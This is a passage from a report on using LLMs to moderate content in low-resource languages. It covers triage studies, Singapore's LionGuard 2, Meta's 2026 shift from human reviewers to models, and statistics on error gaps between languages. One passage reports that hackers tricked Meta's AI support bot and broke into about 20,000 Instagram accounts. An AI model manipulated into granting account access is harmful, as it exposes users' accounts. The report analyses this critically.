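|---|---|---|
| All three copies of GPT-4o agreed | 143 | 112 (78%) |
| People from Indonesia and Germany decided | 28 | 21 (75%) |
| Whole system | 171 | 133 (78%) |
| GPT-4o baseline, average of three runs | 171 | 71% |

People had to judge only 28 of the 171 comments, which cut the number needing human review by 83.6%. They got 21 of those 28 right, compared with about 12, 16 and 17 for the three copies of GPT-4o and an average of about 19 for the baseline. Human review therefore added roughly two to nine correct answers, depending on the comparison. The whole system did slightly worse than the baseline on comments that required factual knowledge, but 20 points better on those that drew on internet culture.

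In a separate test on 12 comments, the notes raised the accuracy of non-Korean reviewers from 22% to 61%. The reviewers judged the same comments twice, so a second look may explain part of the gain. GPT-4o also improved with the notes, from 67% to 92%. These results are good evidence that the notes help, but they weaken the case for giving them to reviewers who don't know the culture, because the model was more accurate with them.

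The system's main weakness is that nobody reviews a unanimous decision. All three copies of GPT-4o agreed on the wrong decision for 31 comments, so no person saw them. The Korean annotators had all agreed on 14 of these, so a Korean reviewer would probably have found them clear. Agreement between copies of one model is a poor guide to whether a case is easy.

Park and colleagues also found that Korean annotators matched the dataset's final labels 89% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the three non-Korean reviewers. The comparison is unfair to the non-Korean reviewers, because their figure covers only the 28 disputed comments. The Korean figure may also be too high, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the final label.

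Korean has so much text online that a search will often find an article explaining a name or a joke. A search for *sipangwi* in 2022 might have returned only the song, and a Kenyan would then have had to write the note. Swahili speakers would also need to check a sample of the unanimous decisions, or the platform would never learn about mistakes like the 31 in the Korean test.

### Local training data in Singapore

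A platform can also try to improve the model's scores. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government uses to screen text in its own applications, such as messages to and from a chatbot. The classifier covers English, Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil.

The team collected comments from Singaporean forums, many of them in Singlish. Labelling them all by hand would have taken too long, so six people and six LLMs labelled a sample. The team used a statistical test to find the three LLMs that agreed best with the people, and those three labelled the rest. Texts on which the LLMs disagreed were discarded. The team also added some public English data and some comments that an LLM had rewritten as chatbot requests. The final training set had 26,207 examples, far fewer than the 1.9 million used to train PolyGuard.

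The resulting classifier is small enough to retrain in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, although it needs an OpenAI model to convert text into numbers first. Its performance depended mostly on local training data. Its average F1 was 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, compared with 45.3 when trained only on public English data.

These are F1 scores on a test of harmful text written for Singapore:

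| System | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| The previous LionGuard | 58.4 | 69.1 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |

LionGuard 2 was by far the best system in Singlish, but three other systems, including its predecessor, did better in Tamil. The method improved moderation most in Singlish, the language of the training data. Tamil appeared in that data only where people had mixed it into Singlish.

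A version trained on Singlish comments alone had an F1 of 50.9 in Tamil, but this fell to 23.1 when the team added the same comments translated into Malay and Tamil by an LLM. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost some of the abuse or got the context wrong. Forum insults may be harder to translate accurately than the chatbot conversations in PolyGuard's training data.

The six people's labels made the LLMs' labels credible, but mainly for the kind of text the six had labelled. Their agreement with an LLM about Singlish is weak evidence that it can label Tamil. A Tamil version would need real Tamil comments, and Tamil speakers would have to label a sample of them before the team chose the LLMs. The team would also have to look at the texts on which the LLMs disagreed, because discarding them could remove indirect threats like *madoadoa* from the training data.

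Tan and colleagues had native speakers write 391 test cases to expose the classifier's weaknesses, and its performance in Tamil was again only moderate. They advise using the classifier with human oversight where the stakes are high.

### Advice before a post goes up

Das and colleagues designed Mod-Guide to advise people on their own writing. A user in Bangladesh enters a draft, and GPT-4 responds in Bengali, identifying possible problems and suggesting a revision. The user can choose whether it responds as a teacher, mediator, judge, community representative or protector of minorities.

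The advice draws on texts and explanations from community members, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma, an Indigenous people. When a user enters a draft, software finds the most similar passages in this collection and adds them to GPT-4's instructions. Community members can therefore add or correct an explanation without retraining the model, and a user could in principle see where a piece of advice came from.

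Wrongful flags do less harm here than in automatic removal because the writer can ignore them, but they still need to be rare. If Mod-Guide flagged 5% of harmless drafts, someone who wrote 20 posts a week would get about one needless warning a week and might stop reading the warnings.

Advice is also a weak response to a threat. Acting as a mediator, Mod-Guide explained that the post offering to help break Hindu idols could offend people who value idol worship, and suggested rewriting it to promote mutual respect. It did not address the offer to break the idols. A writer who meant no harm might learn from this advice, but one who meant the threat could repeat it more politely.

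Two community experts reviewed ten of the system's responses, and 15 people chose the advice they found most useful. Bengali and Indigenous participants preferred different roles, while Muslims and Hindus showed no clear difference. Neither result is strong, because so few people took part and three of them had also helped in earlier stages. Das and colleagues didn't test whether anyone changed a post after reading the advice.

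The collection can't cover everything that Hindus or Chakma people find hurtful, and members of the same community may disagree about an example. Das and colleagues argue that the collection should be a starting point that communities extend. Extending it requires people from each community to keep contributing, and a platform would have to decide whether to pay them.

### Who reads the queue

Triage also affects what a model learns. If reviewers read only high-scoring posts, their decisions provide new training labels only for posts the model already flags. It would get many more examples of familiar slurs and none of *madoadoa*. Reviewers could also read some low-scoring posts, but hate is rare among them. At the rate in the earlier example, a reviewer who read 80 of them a day would find about one hateful post every eight working days.

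Neumann and colleagues argue that LLMs should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility when a user contests a decision. They also warn that volunteer moderators who stop applying their community's rules lose expertise, and that the rules may gradually change to suit what the model can handle. A commercial team could have similar problems, since Swahili reviewers who see only what the model sends them would have fewer chances to notice a new use of a song.

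Platforms can ask users to do some of this work. X's Community Notes lets users add context to posts, and a note needs good ratings from people with different political views before everyone can see it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which examines notes on Greek posts, warns that a small language may have too few raters even when their views are balanced. A note also leaves the post online, so readers in the Kenyan town might learn what *madoadoa* meant in 2007–08 but could still see the comment naming the street.

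## Meta's replacement of reviewers in 2026

During 2026, Meta gave LLMs a large share of the moderation decisions that people used to make on Facebook and Instagram, rather than using them only to sort posts or brief reviewers. This is the biggest case so far of models replacing human moderators.

### What Meta announced in March

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg named Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators.

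In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Each day they also stopped 5,000 attempts to trick people out of their login details, which no review team had caught. User reports of fake accounts for the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.

Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only when it consistently does better than current methods. People still write the policies, train and check the systems, and make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

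This condition is weaker than it may look, because the system has to beat current methods, not the experienced reviewers. If the current method in some language is a classifier plus machine translation, a system could pass and still make many mistakes, though users would be better off if the test was sound. Meta doesn't specify whether a system has to pass separately in each language.

Meta stated that the systems work in the languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, took this to mean 98% of languages, which would be more than 2,400 of the nearly 2,500 that Joshi and colleagues sorted. But a company can reach 98% of people online with far fewer languages, because so many people share the largest ones.

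If 5 billion people are online, the remaining 2% is 100 million people. The 98% figure also depends on how Meta counts bilingual people. A Quechua speaker who also speaks Spanish could fall within the 98% even if the system couldn't read Quechua. Meta's announcement doesn't list the languages or give a new total to compare with the earlier 80.

Meta claims that the systems understand cultural nuance and regional slang, and supports this with the example of a fake website for a sporting goods store. The system detected a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that the system can identify what *madoadoa* meant in 2007–08.

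### Half of human review by June

In late June, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over about half of all requests for human review at Meta. Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

Some outlets reported the 90% figure without limiting it to specific content formats. Hutchinson (2026) applied it to employees in the headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, and APC applied it to Meta's content moderation as a whole. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) has a similar headline, but its text limits the figure to specific formats. Suppose those formats make up 40% of reviewers' work and LLMs continue to handle half of the rest.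 The LLMs' overall share would be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. The share of jobs lost could differ from both 90% and 66%.

Half of human review is also much less than half of moderation, because older software already handled most removals. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025:

| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed automatically |
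|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Sexual solicitation and explicit language | 645,000 | 78% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 81% |

People made nearly nine in ten removals for violence and incitement, one of the rules that the *madoadoa* post might break. Replacing reviewers would therefore change the moderation of threats far more than that of spam. The News International and heise online don't name the content types in the 90% plan. Language will matter a great deal if Meta means threats in comments, but little if it means nudity.

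The pace is hard to reconcile with the gradual transition Meta promised in March, unless much of the change had already happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the change to 2025. Meta wrote that year that it was beginning to see LLMs outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

The first job losses were among contractors. In May, Meta also cut about 8,000 of its own jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff. APC reports that the cuts included jobs on Meta's integrity teams, which work on problems such as hate speech and disinformation.

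In August, a Reuters investigation revealed that the May cuts were part of a wider plan. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, executives had considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60% and giving the work to AI agents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cancelled a second round of cuts planned for November. In the year to June, code changes to Meta's internal systems rose 220%, but changes that gave users new or better features rose only 36%.

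Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that Meta wouldn't tell Reuters which teams the most drastic scenarios covered. The investigation is good evidence that Meta expected too much of AI agents in engineering, but it doesn't establish how well Meta's moderation models perform.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta told the Financial Times that, in tests since March, its LLMs had made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Suppose reviewers correctly remove 1,000 posts and wrongly remove 100. With Meta's percentages, an LLM would correctly remove 1,100 and wrongly remove 87, so precision would rise modestly, from 90.9% to 92.7%. This assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals, which Meta's statement doesn't make clear.

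The average is much weaker than the March result for sexual solicitation. If the tests are comparable, the systems must have outperformed people by less than 13% in some other areas, and may have done worse than people in a few.

Older methods also judged sexual solicitation especially poorly, which left more room for improvement. In the EU in early 2025, Facebook restored about 58 posts for every 100 appeals against removals for solicitation or explicit language. For hateful conduct, it restored about 12 per 100 appeals, although reviewers may have rejected some valid appeals.

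In November, Meta gave the Guardian the same two percentages and attributed them to its "latest tests". But according to The Decoder, Meta had told staff by June to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta may therefore have repeated an old result, although two models could produce identical averages. A platform needs to retest after a switch because the new model may misclassify posts that the old one classified correctly.

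Meta also publishes its precision for each platform as a whole. The 2025 figures below come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and the 2026 figures from its latest enforcement report.

| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| End of June 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

Facebook's figures barely changed and Instagram's rose. Both should have fallen if LLMs had caused a general surge in wrongful removals by June. But the figures end five months before the Guardian's article and don't include violating content that Meta missed.

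Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people see breaks a rule, based on labelled samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help with this measurement too. If a model that misreads *madoadoa* also labels the samples, a rule-breaking post containing the word will stay up and be counted as harmless in the statistics.

A change in labelling can shift these estimates considerably. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed partly to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. This rise was proportionally larger than the later fall on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to LLMs.

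Even if LLMs caused the whole improvement on Facebook, it would be weak evidence of how well they moderate in low-resource languages. Meta treats nudity as "language agnostic" and sends it to a pool of about 4,600 reviewers who don't need to know the language of the post.

### Figures for Maltese and Irish

Meta publishes some figures for individual languages in its EU report, but those below date from early 2025, before the March announcement. They show the share of automated removals that Facebook later reversed and the number of people who reviewed EU posts in each language for Facebook and Instagram.

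| Language | Automated removals reversed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 3 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

Maltese has the highest reversal rate of the EU's 24 official languages and Irish has one of the lowest, although both are low-resource. Staffing doesn't explain the pattern either, since Facebook reversed a fifth of its automated removals in Spanish, the language with the most reviewers.

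These aren't error rates because, as Meta points out, some restored posts had broken the rules and some wrongly removed posts never come back. A low rate in Irish could mean that the software made few mistakes, or that nobody at Meta could recognise them. The high rate in Maltese could reflect bad software or users who appealed more often. Meta also doesn't publish the number of removals behind each percentage, so the Maltese figure could be based on very few posts.

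A more serious problem is that Meta may have had too few reviewers to test the LLM in Maltese and Irish. In 2025, Meta tested new automated tools by running them on current posts without letting them act, then having reviewers check what the tools would have done. With these staff numbers, one person would have had to check every decision that needed a Maltese speaker, and nobody could have checked those that needed an Irish speaker. Meta may have hired outside speakers for its 2026 tests. If it didn't, it had no experienced Irish-language reviewer to compare the LLM with.

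A shortage of reviewers also affects how LLMs are trained. According to heise online, Meta trained the LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Thousands of people could supply such decisions in Spanish, but only one in Maltese.

The EU's reporting rules don't cover Swahili, Tamil or Quechua, and Meta didn't include even figures like these for them in the March announcement, the overview of its latest enforcement report or the percentages it gave the newspapers. The public evidence on individual low-resource languages is therefore mainly about two European ones, and it describes the software Meta used before the new systems.

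### What employees told the newspapers

Anonymous Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account in November. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem, only to find that the teams no longer existed.

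The employees described the remaining groups as "skeleton teams", but summaries of the article differ on how small they are. Harrison Dupré writes that some have two-thirds or half of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. The two-thirds figure would leave a team of 30 with 20 people in the first account and 10 in the second.

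An employee also said that knowing someone at Meta no longer helps much in a difficult case. It used to help, as it did for the Tanzanian creator who got a fake account removed by emailing someone there. If this no longer works, some users have lost their most effective way to get a mistake corrected, and a test of labelling accuracy wouldn't measure that loss.

Meta is offering users an AI support assistant instead, which can take reports, explain removals and show people how to appeal. It usually replies within five seconds, in every language that Facebook and Instagram support. A quick reply is little help if the assistant misunderstands the complaint. Automated support also creates security risks. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot and broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

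The employees' accounts deserve attention because staff can see failures that a company's tests don't cover. But people who deal with complaints mostly see decisions that went wrong, and they may not know how often the previous reviewers made the same mistakes. Some employees may also resent a change that put colleagues out of work. Neither summary gives an error rate or names a language, so "outside English" could refer to Spanish, Swahili or any other language.

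The Financial Times had heard similar complaints in June. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Insiders also criticised how Meta measured performance, which the company defended. The complaints are more credible because two newspapers reported them, though both may have spoken to some of the same people.

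A count by the group Repro Uncensored points in the same direction. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, more than six times the 2025 monthly rate. The count depends on which cases reach the group, and some of the accounts may have broken the rules. Nearly half of those six months also came before the March announcement.

Meta's averages and its employees' complaints could both be accurate, because systems that do well on average can still do badly in a particular language. The company could answer the complaint about other languages by reporting misses and wrongful removals for each one. Its reply to the Guardian instead repeated the two averages, denied political bias and pointed out that users can appeal.

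### The Oversight Board's inquiry

In March, the Oversight Board cautiously welcomed Meta's plan. Aswad and colleagues thought it could reduce wrongful removals, spare reviewers some of the worst material and improve moderation in low-resource languages. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones".

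The Oversight Board began a wider inquiry on 1 October. It announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it would write guidance for all companies that use LLMs to moderate posts. It asked the public for research on low-resource languages and advice on how to audit the systems and when to send a post to a human reviewer. It will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system.

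That access could make the inquiry much more informative than outside research. Academics can send the Board tests of models that anyone can download or pay to use, but they can't run the same cases through Meta's system. The Board could ask Meta for the violations it missed and the content it wrongly removed in Swahili before and after the switch to Muse Spark, with speakers from Kenya and Tanzania deciding the correct labels. Because the access is confidential, the Board may need Meta's agreement to publish the results.

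## Whether replacement narrows or widens the gap between languages

The last premise in the argument for replacement is that speakers of low-resource languages end up better served than they are now. This depends on how many harmful posts stay up and how many harmless ones come down in their language. Whether AI narrows the gap between languages is a different question, because it also depends on how well English posts are moderated.

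### Better off and further behind

Suppose a platform catches 60% of harmful posts in English and none in a second language, where it has no reviewers. It then switches to an LLM that catches 90% in English and 20% in the second language. These figures are invented.

| | English | Second language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught, before | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| Harmful posts caught, after | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
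| Harmless posts removed, before | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| Harmless posts removed, after | 1% | 6% | 5 points |

Speakers of the second language gain some protection, because the platform used to miss every harmful post in their language and now misses 80%. But the share it misses in English falls from 40% to 10%, so the gap in detection grows from 60 percentage points to 70. The gap grows even more in relative terms, because the miss rate in the second language was 2.5 times the English rate and is now eight times.

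Wrongful removals inevitably increase in the second language because the platform removed no posts there before. In a feed of 10,000 posts, 100 of them harmful, the LLM would take down 20 harmful posts and 594 harmless ones. Whether these speakers seem better or worse off depends on whether one looks only at detection rates or only at wrongful removals.

For the families in the Kenyan town, the quality of moderation in their own language matters more than the gap with English. They need the platform to remove the post about *madoadoa*, and better moderation in English neither helps nor harms them. The gap still matters because it gives an idea of what the same company can achieve where it makes more effort. A wide gap may also attract abuse to the language with weaker moderation, since some Quechua speakers already post things that a platform would remove in Spanish.

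A platform could also close the gap by moderating English as badly as it moderates other languages, which would help nobody. Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing the error rate for the worst-served language alongside the gap, because the comparison is meant to protect that language's speakers.

### How an average can hide a decline

Suppose 95 of every 100 moderation errors on a platform occur in large languages and the other 5 in small ones. A new system cuts errors by 15% in the large languages and increases them by 25% in the small ones:

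large languages: 95 × 0.85 = 80.75

small languages: 5 × 1.25 = 6.25

total: 87

The platform can truthfully announce 13% fewer errors. Meta reported the same percentage for its LLMs, but this example is hypothetical, and Meta's figure is equally consistent with improvement in every language.

Errors in the large languages fall by 14.25, so errors in the small ones could rise from 5 to 19.25, nearly four times as many, before the overall total stopped falling. A platform that wants to rule this out has to publish results for each language, based on enough test cases to be reliable.

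### Separating a real gap from chance

Some language will always come last in a comparison, even if a system serves all languages equally well. Sabadin and colleagues simulated tests in which every language had a true error rate of 10%, then recorded the gap between the best and worst results. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

| Test cases per language | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
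|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

If the true error rate is 10% in every language, testing ten languages on 100 cases each still produces an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst results by chance. The standard deviation of each language's measured error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 points, so one language might have 6 errors and another 15. The best and worst of ten results are on average about three standard deviations apart. The gap due to chance grows with more languages and shrinks with more cases per language.

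A permutation test checks whether a gap between languages is larger than chance would likely produce. The researcher pools the results from all the languages, randomly reassigns them while keeping the number of cases per language the same, and recalculates the gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. If many cases come from the same template, the researcher has to shuffle whole templates instead of single cases.

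The larger Qwen3Guard flagged harmless cases at rates that differed by 11.2 points between the best and worst languages. Shuffling produced an average gap of 11.6 points, so this result is no evidence that the model treated the languages differently. The gap in missed implicit hate was 68.6 points, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The gap expected by chance was 23.5 points, which is high because each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate.

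The bootstrap, a more familiar method, gives misleading answers here. It resamples the cases within each language many times to produce a confidence interval for the gap. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations with ten languages, the interval never included zero when the true gap was zero, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the 95% confidence interval contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

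A test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language is 10 points worse than the others, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. It needs that many harmful posts and that many harmless ones, and that many for each kind of harm a platform wants to compare.

The slowest part of building a test set is finding harmful posts. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as in the 2022 audit of Twitter, people would have to read about 69,000 random posts to find 200 hateful ones. At 100 posts an hour, that takes 690 hours. TikTok had 17 moderators for Estonian, according to INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate. Together they could finish in about a week, while the one person who reviewed Maltese for Meta in early 2025 would need about 17 weeks. Testing only reported posts would be quicker, but it would leave out harmful posts that nobody reported.

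### The case for narrowing

The best argument that replacement would narrow the gap is that many languages have so little protection now. A model that catches a fifth of harmful posts is better than no moderator at all, and Facebook had two people for Sinhala when riots broke out in Sri Lanka. Even in larger languages, extreme material has got past Meta's checks. APC reports that in 2024 Meta approved 14 of 22 ads containing anti-Muslim abuse in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English, and approved three more after minor changes. Some of the ads called for the elimination of Muslims. Current LLMs are fairly good at recognising language that explicit, so they might have stopped many of these ads.

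An LLM also makes it cheap to extend moderation to another language. A platform that relies on people has to recruit, train and supervise a team for each language, while a platform that uses an LLM can send the new posts to a model it already runs. This matters most for languages with few users, because a company has little commercial reason to pay for a team to cover them.

Aswad and colleagues, the Oversight Board co-chairs who cautiously welcomed Meta's plan, also want regular audits of the system's real decisions so that people can correct and retrain it. That condition reduces the savings, because each language needs an auditor who can read it.

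Models have also improved, and the weaker languages have sometimes gained the most, as in Qwen Team's own tests of its guard models. But when Sabadin and colleagues tested models from the same family, the difference in AUC between the best and worst languages was greater for the larger model (0.29) than for the small one (0.20).

Qwen Team averaged results across 30 less prominent languages, while Sabadin and colleagues looked at the worst-performing language and tested harder cases. The gap between languages could therefore disappear on obvious cases but remain on difficult ones.

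### Refusing a request and judging a post

Optimists can also cite evidence on how chatbots respond to harmful requests. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier safety test on 13 newer models and found almost no overall difference between language groups. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, although a few open models still had large gaps.

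Whether replacement narrows or widens the gap between languages depends on the task. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) studied models that can use tools, such as one that retrieves web pages. Eight models called a tool for 83.1% of harmful requests in Hindi and 61.7% in English, but they responded to harmless requests nearly the same way in both languages.

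Even if the gap in refusals had closed completely, the same models might still moderate posts better in some languages than in others. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime usually has to describe what they want, which makes the harm clear from the request. Someone who posts *Tuondoe madoadoa kabla ya uchaguzi* is writing for neighbours who already know what *madoadoa* ("spots") means, and has no reason to explain it to a model.

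Different mistakes also matter in the two tasks. A chatbot can avoid unsafe answers by refusing every request, whereas a moderator has to leave acceptable posts up. A model may also give few unsafe answers because it understands the language poorly. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests in Somali, and most of the answers from three of them were incoherent, off-topic or otherwise impossible to classify. An incoherent answer gives no dangerous help, but a model that produces one probably can't moderate Somali posts. This is less of a concern for the leading models, which handle many low-resource languages much better.

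There is also some evidence that models detect more harm than their refusals suggest. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in lower-resource languages even though their internal representations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This signal was weaker than in high-resource languages, which is consistent with Oppong and colleagues' measurements in Hausa and Swahili. A developer might be able to use it for moderation even when the chatbot answers the harmful request.

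How useful the signal would be depends on how hard the harmless prompts are to tell from harmful ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, on English prompts and tested it in other languages. The first test used easy harmless prompts, and the second used difficult ones. A score of 1 means the probe separated harmful and harmless prompts perfectly.

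| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Difficult harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Amharic was about two points behind French on the easy test and 43 points behind on the difficult one. The pattern was similar in a second family of models. The tests used prompts rather than social media posts, and a probe trained on Amharic examples might do better. But moderators see many harmless posts that are difficult to classify, such as one from a resident who quotes *madoadoa* to condemn it. A company that tested its system only on easy cases could honestly report that it had closed the gap, even if Amharic speakers were still having harmless posts like that one removed.

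### The case for entrenchment

Critics worry that replacing moderators with a model that handles their language badly could also remove the means of improving the model. Native-speaking moderators' decisions become training labels, and the moderators notice when the system starts getting a word wrong. If they leave, the model's mistakes may continue without anyone at the company knowing. So many of a US company's staff and users, and so many journalists, speak English that somebody will probably notice a serious failure in that language. The moderators may have been the only people at the company who could notice one in Tigrinya.

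APC makes a broader version of this argument about Meta's cuts to its integrity teams and cites X as a precedent. After Musk took over and cut safety staff, the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted 58% more uses of derogatory terms for gay men and 62% more for transgender people. X also reinstated suspended accounts in this period, so the staff cuts can't explain the whole increase. The cuts also began in 2022, before platforms used LLMs as Meta does now, so X is better evidence about the risks of cutting staff than about the risks of replacing them with models.

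Optimists can answer that a company doesn't need a large first-line team to keep this knowledge. Five Swahili speakers might improve the system more by checking random samples, writing notes on new slang and deciding difficult appeals than 50 would by reviewing posts for 25 seconds each. This is a good answer if the company keeps the five. Sabadin and colleagues similarly recommend that platforms send uncertain cases in under-served languages to reviewers who speak them.

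Appeals are another way to find mistakes, but they may work worst in the languages where the model is least accurate. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts in English and 100 in a smaller language. English speakers appeal 40 of the removals, and the platform restores 32 posts. Speakers of the smaller language appeal only 20, because the forms are confusing or earlier appeals failed. The model that made the first decision also reviews the appeals, and the platform restores 4 posts. The number of wrongful removals was the same in both languages, but 68 English posts stay down, compared with 96 in the smaller language.

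If the platform removed equally many posts in each language, the share of removals it reversed in the smaller language would be one-eighth of the share in the larger one, which could look like better accuracy. On this problem, the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* quotes a 2019 report that Facebook commissioned from independent experts. The experts wanted Facebook to publish reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy. They also asked for precision and recall for both human and automated decisions.

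Human review of appeals was often poor too. APC describes slow or inadequate responses, especially in markets with little influence over the companies. An LLM could at least explain a removal in the user's own language within seconds. There are also far fewer appeals than posts, so a platform could afford to have native speakers decide them even if a model made the first decision.

Smaller platforms could spread the same weaknesses. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion, describes how a few companies develop the underlying models and smaller ones deploy them. If several platforms used the same model and it misread a Tamil phrase, they could all wrongly remove the same post. If each platform had its own moderation team, at least one might read the phrase correctly. But many small platforms have never had a Tamil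 reviewer, and if the developer fixed the mistake, every platform using the model could benefit.

Cost is the weakest part of the case that replacement widens the gap. Amharic text costs more to process, which could lead a platform to check fewer Amharic posts or use a cheaper model for them, but the difference is small when most of the prompt is an English policy. Paying people to test the system in Amharic would probably cost a platform with few Amharic users much more than the extra tokens.

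### Whether the platform would have hired anyone

The most serious objection is that a model gives a company a reason not to hire human reviewers. Once the company can say that its systems cover Swahili, Kenyan organisations have a harder time arguing that it needs more Swahili reviewers.

How much this matters depends on how likely the company was to hire them. Suppose a small native-speaking team would catch 35% of harmful posts and the model catches 20%. If the company would otherwise have hired the team with probability *p*, then without the model its speakers could expect a detection rate of 35% × *p*. The model leaves them better off when:

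20% > 35% × *p*

This holds if *p* is below about 57%. For most languages *p* was probably far lower, given how few reviewers the platforms hired even after deadly violence. It was still above zero, since one large company eventually hired Quechua speakers and public pressure might have produced more such teams.

The calculation is different where the company has already hired a team. The next table compares three languages on the same invented platform, where detection in English rises from 60% to 90%.

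| Starting point | What the platform does | Harmful posts caught | Gap with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | Adds the model | 0% → 20% | 60 → 70 points |
| A small native-speaking team | Replaces the team with the model | 35% → 20% | 25 → 70 points |
| A small native-speaking team | Uses the model to sort posts for the team | 35% → 50% | 25 → 40 points |

The gap widens in all three cases, but speakers of the first and third languages get better detection than before, while speakers of the second lose protection. A platform could therefore satisfy the fourth premise in one language and violate it in another while using the same model.

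Many of the languages added in Meta's expansion, from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online, probably resemble the first case. Swahili and Quechua, which have had moderators, could resemble the second or the third. Meta hasn't published which languages have lost reviewers, so outsiders can't tell which case each one fits.

Replacing human moderators with a model would improve detection if the moderators were catching fewer rule-breaking posts than the model would. This could easily be the case where moderators rely on machine translations or come from a different country than the users whose posts they review.

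### Who must publish results by language

The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers to report some of this information. The European Commission says they must report the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, though only very large platforms have to break the figures down by official EU language. Article 42, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires these platforms to describe their moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise.

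A later regulation specifies which indicators. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the official template has platforms report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and explain how they calculated them. The wording is awkward because a platform can't calculate recall from removed content alone. It also has to look for harmful posts among those it left up.

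Trujillo and colleagues examined what eight platforms reported in this format for the second half of 2025. The table leaves out LinkedIn, which the paper describes as reporting by language in one place and by country in another. The YouTube figures cover user posts, not ads.

| Platform | How it broke down the figures | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | All 24 official languages | 96% | 52% |
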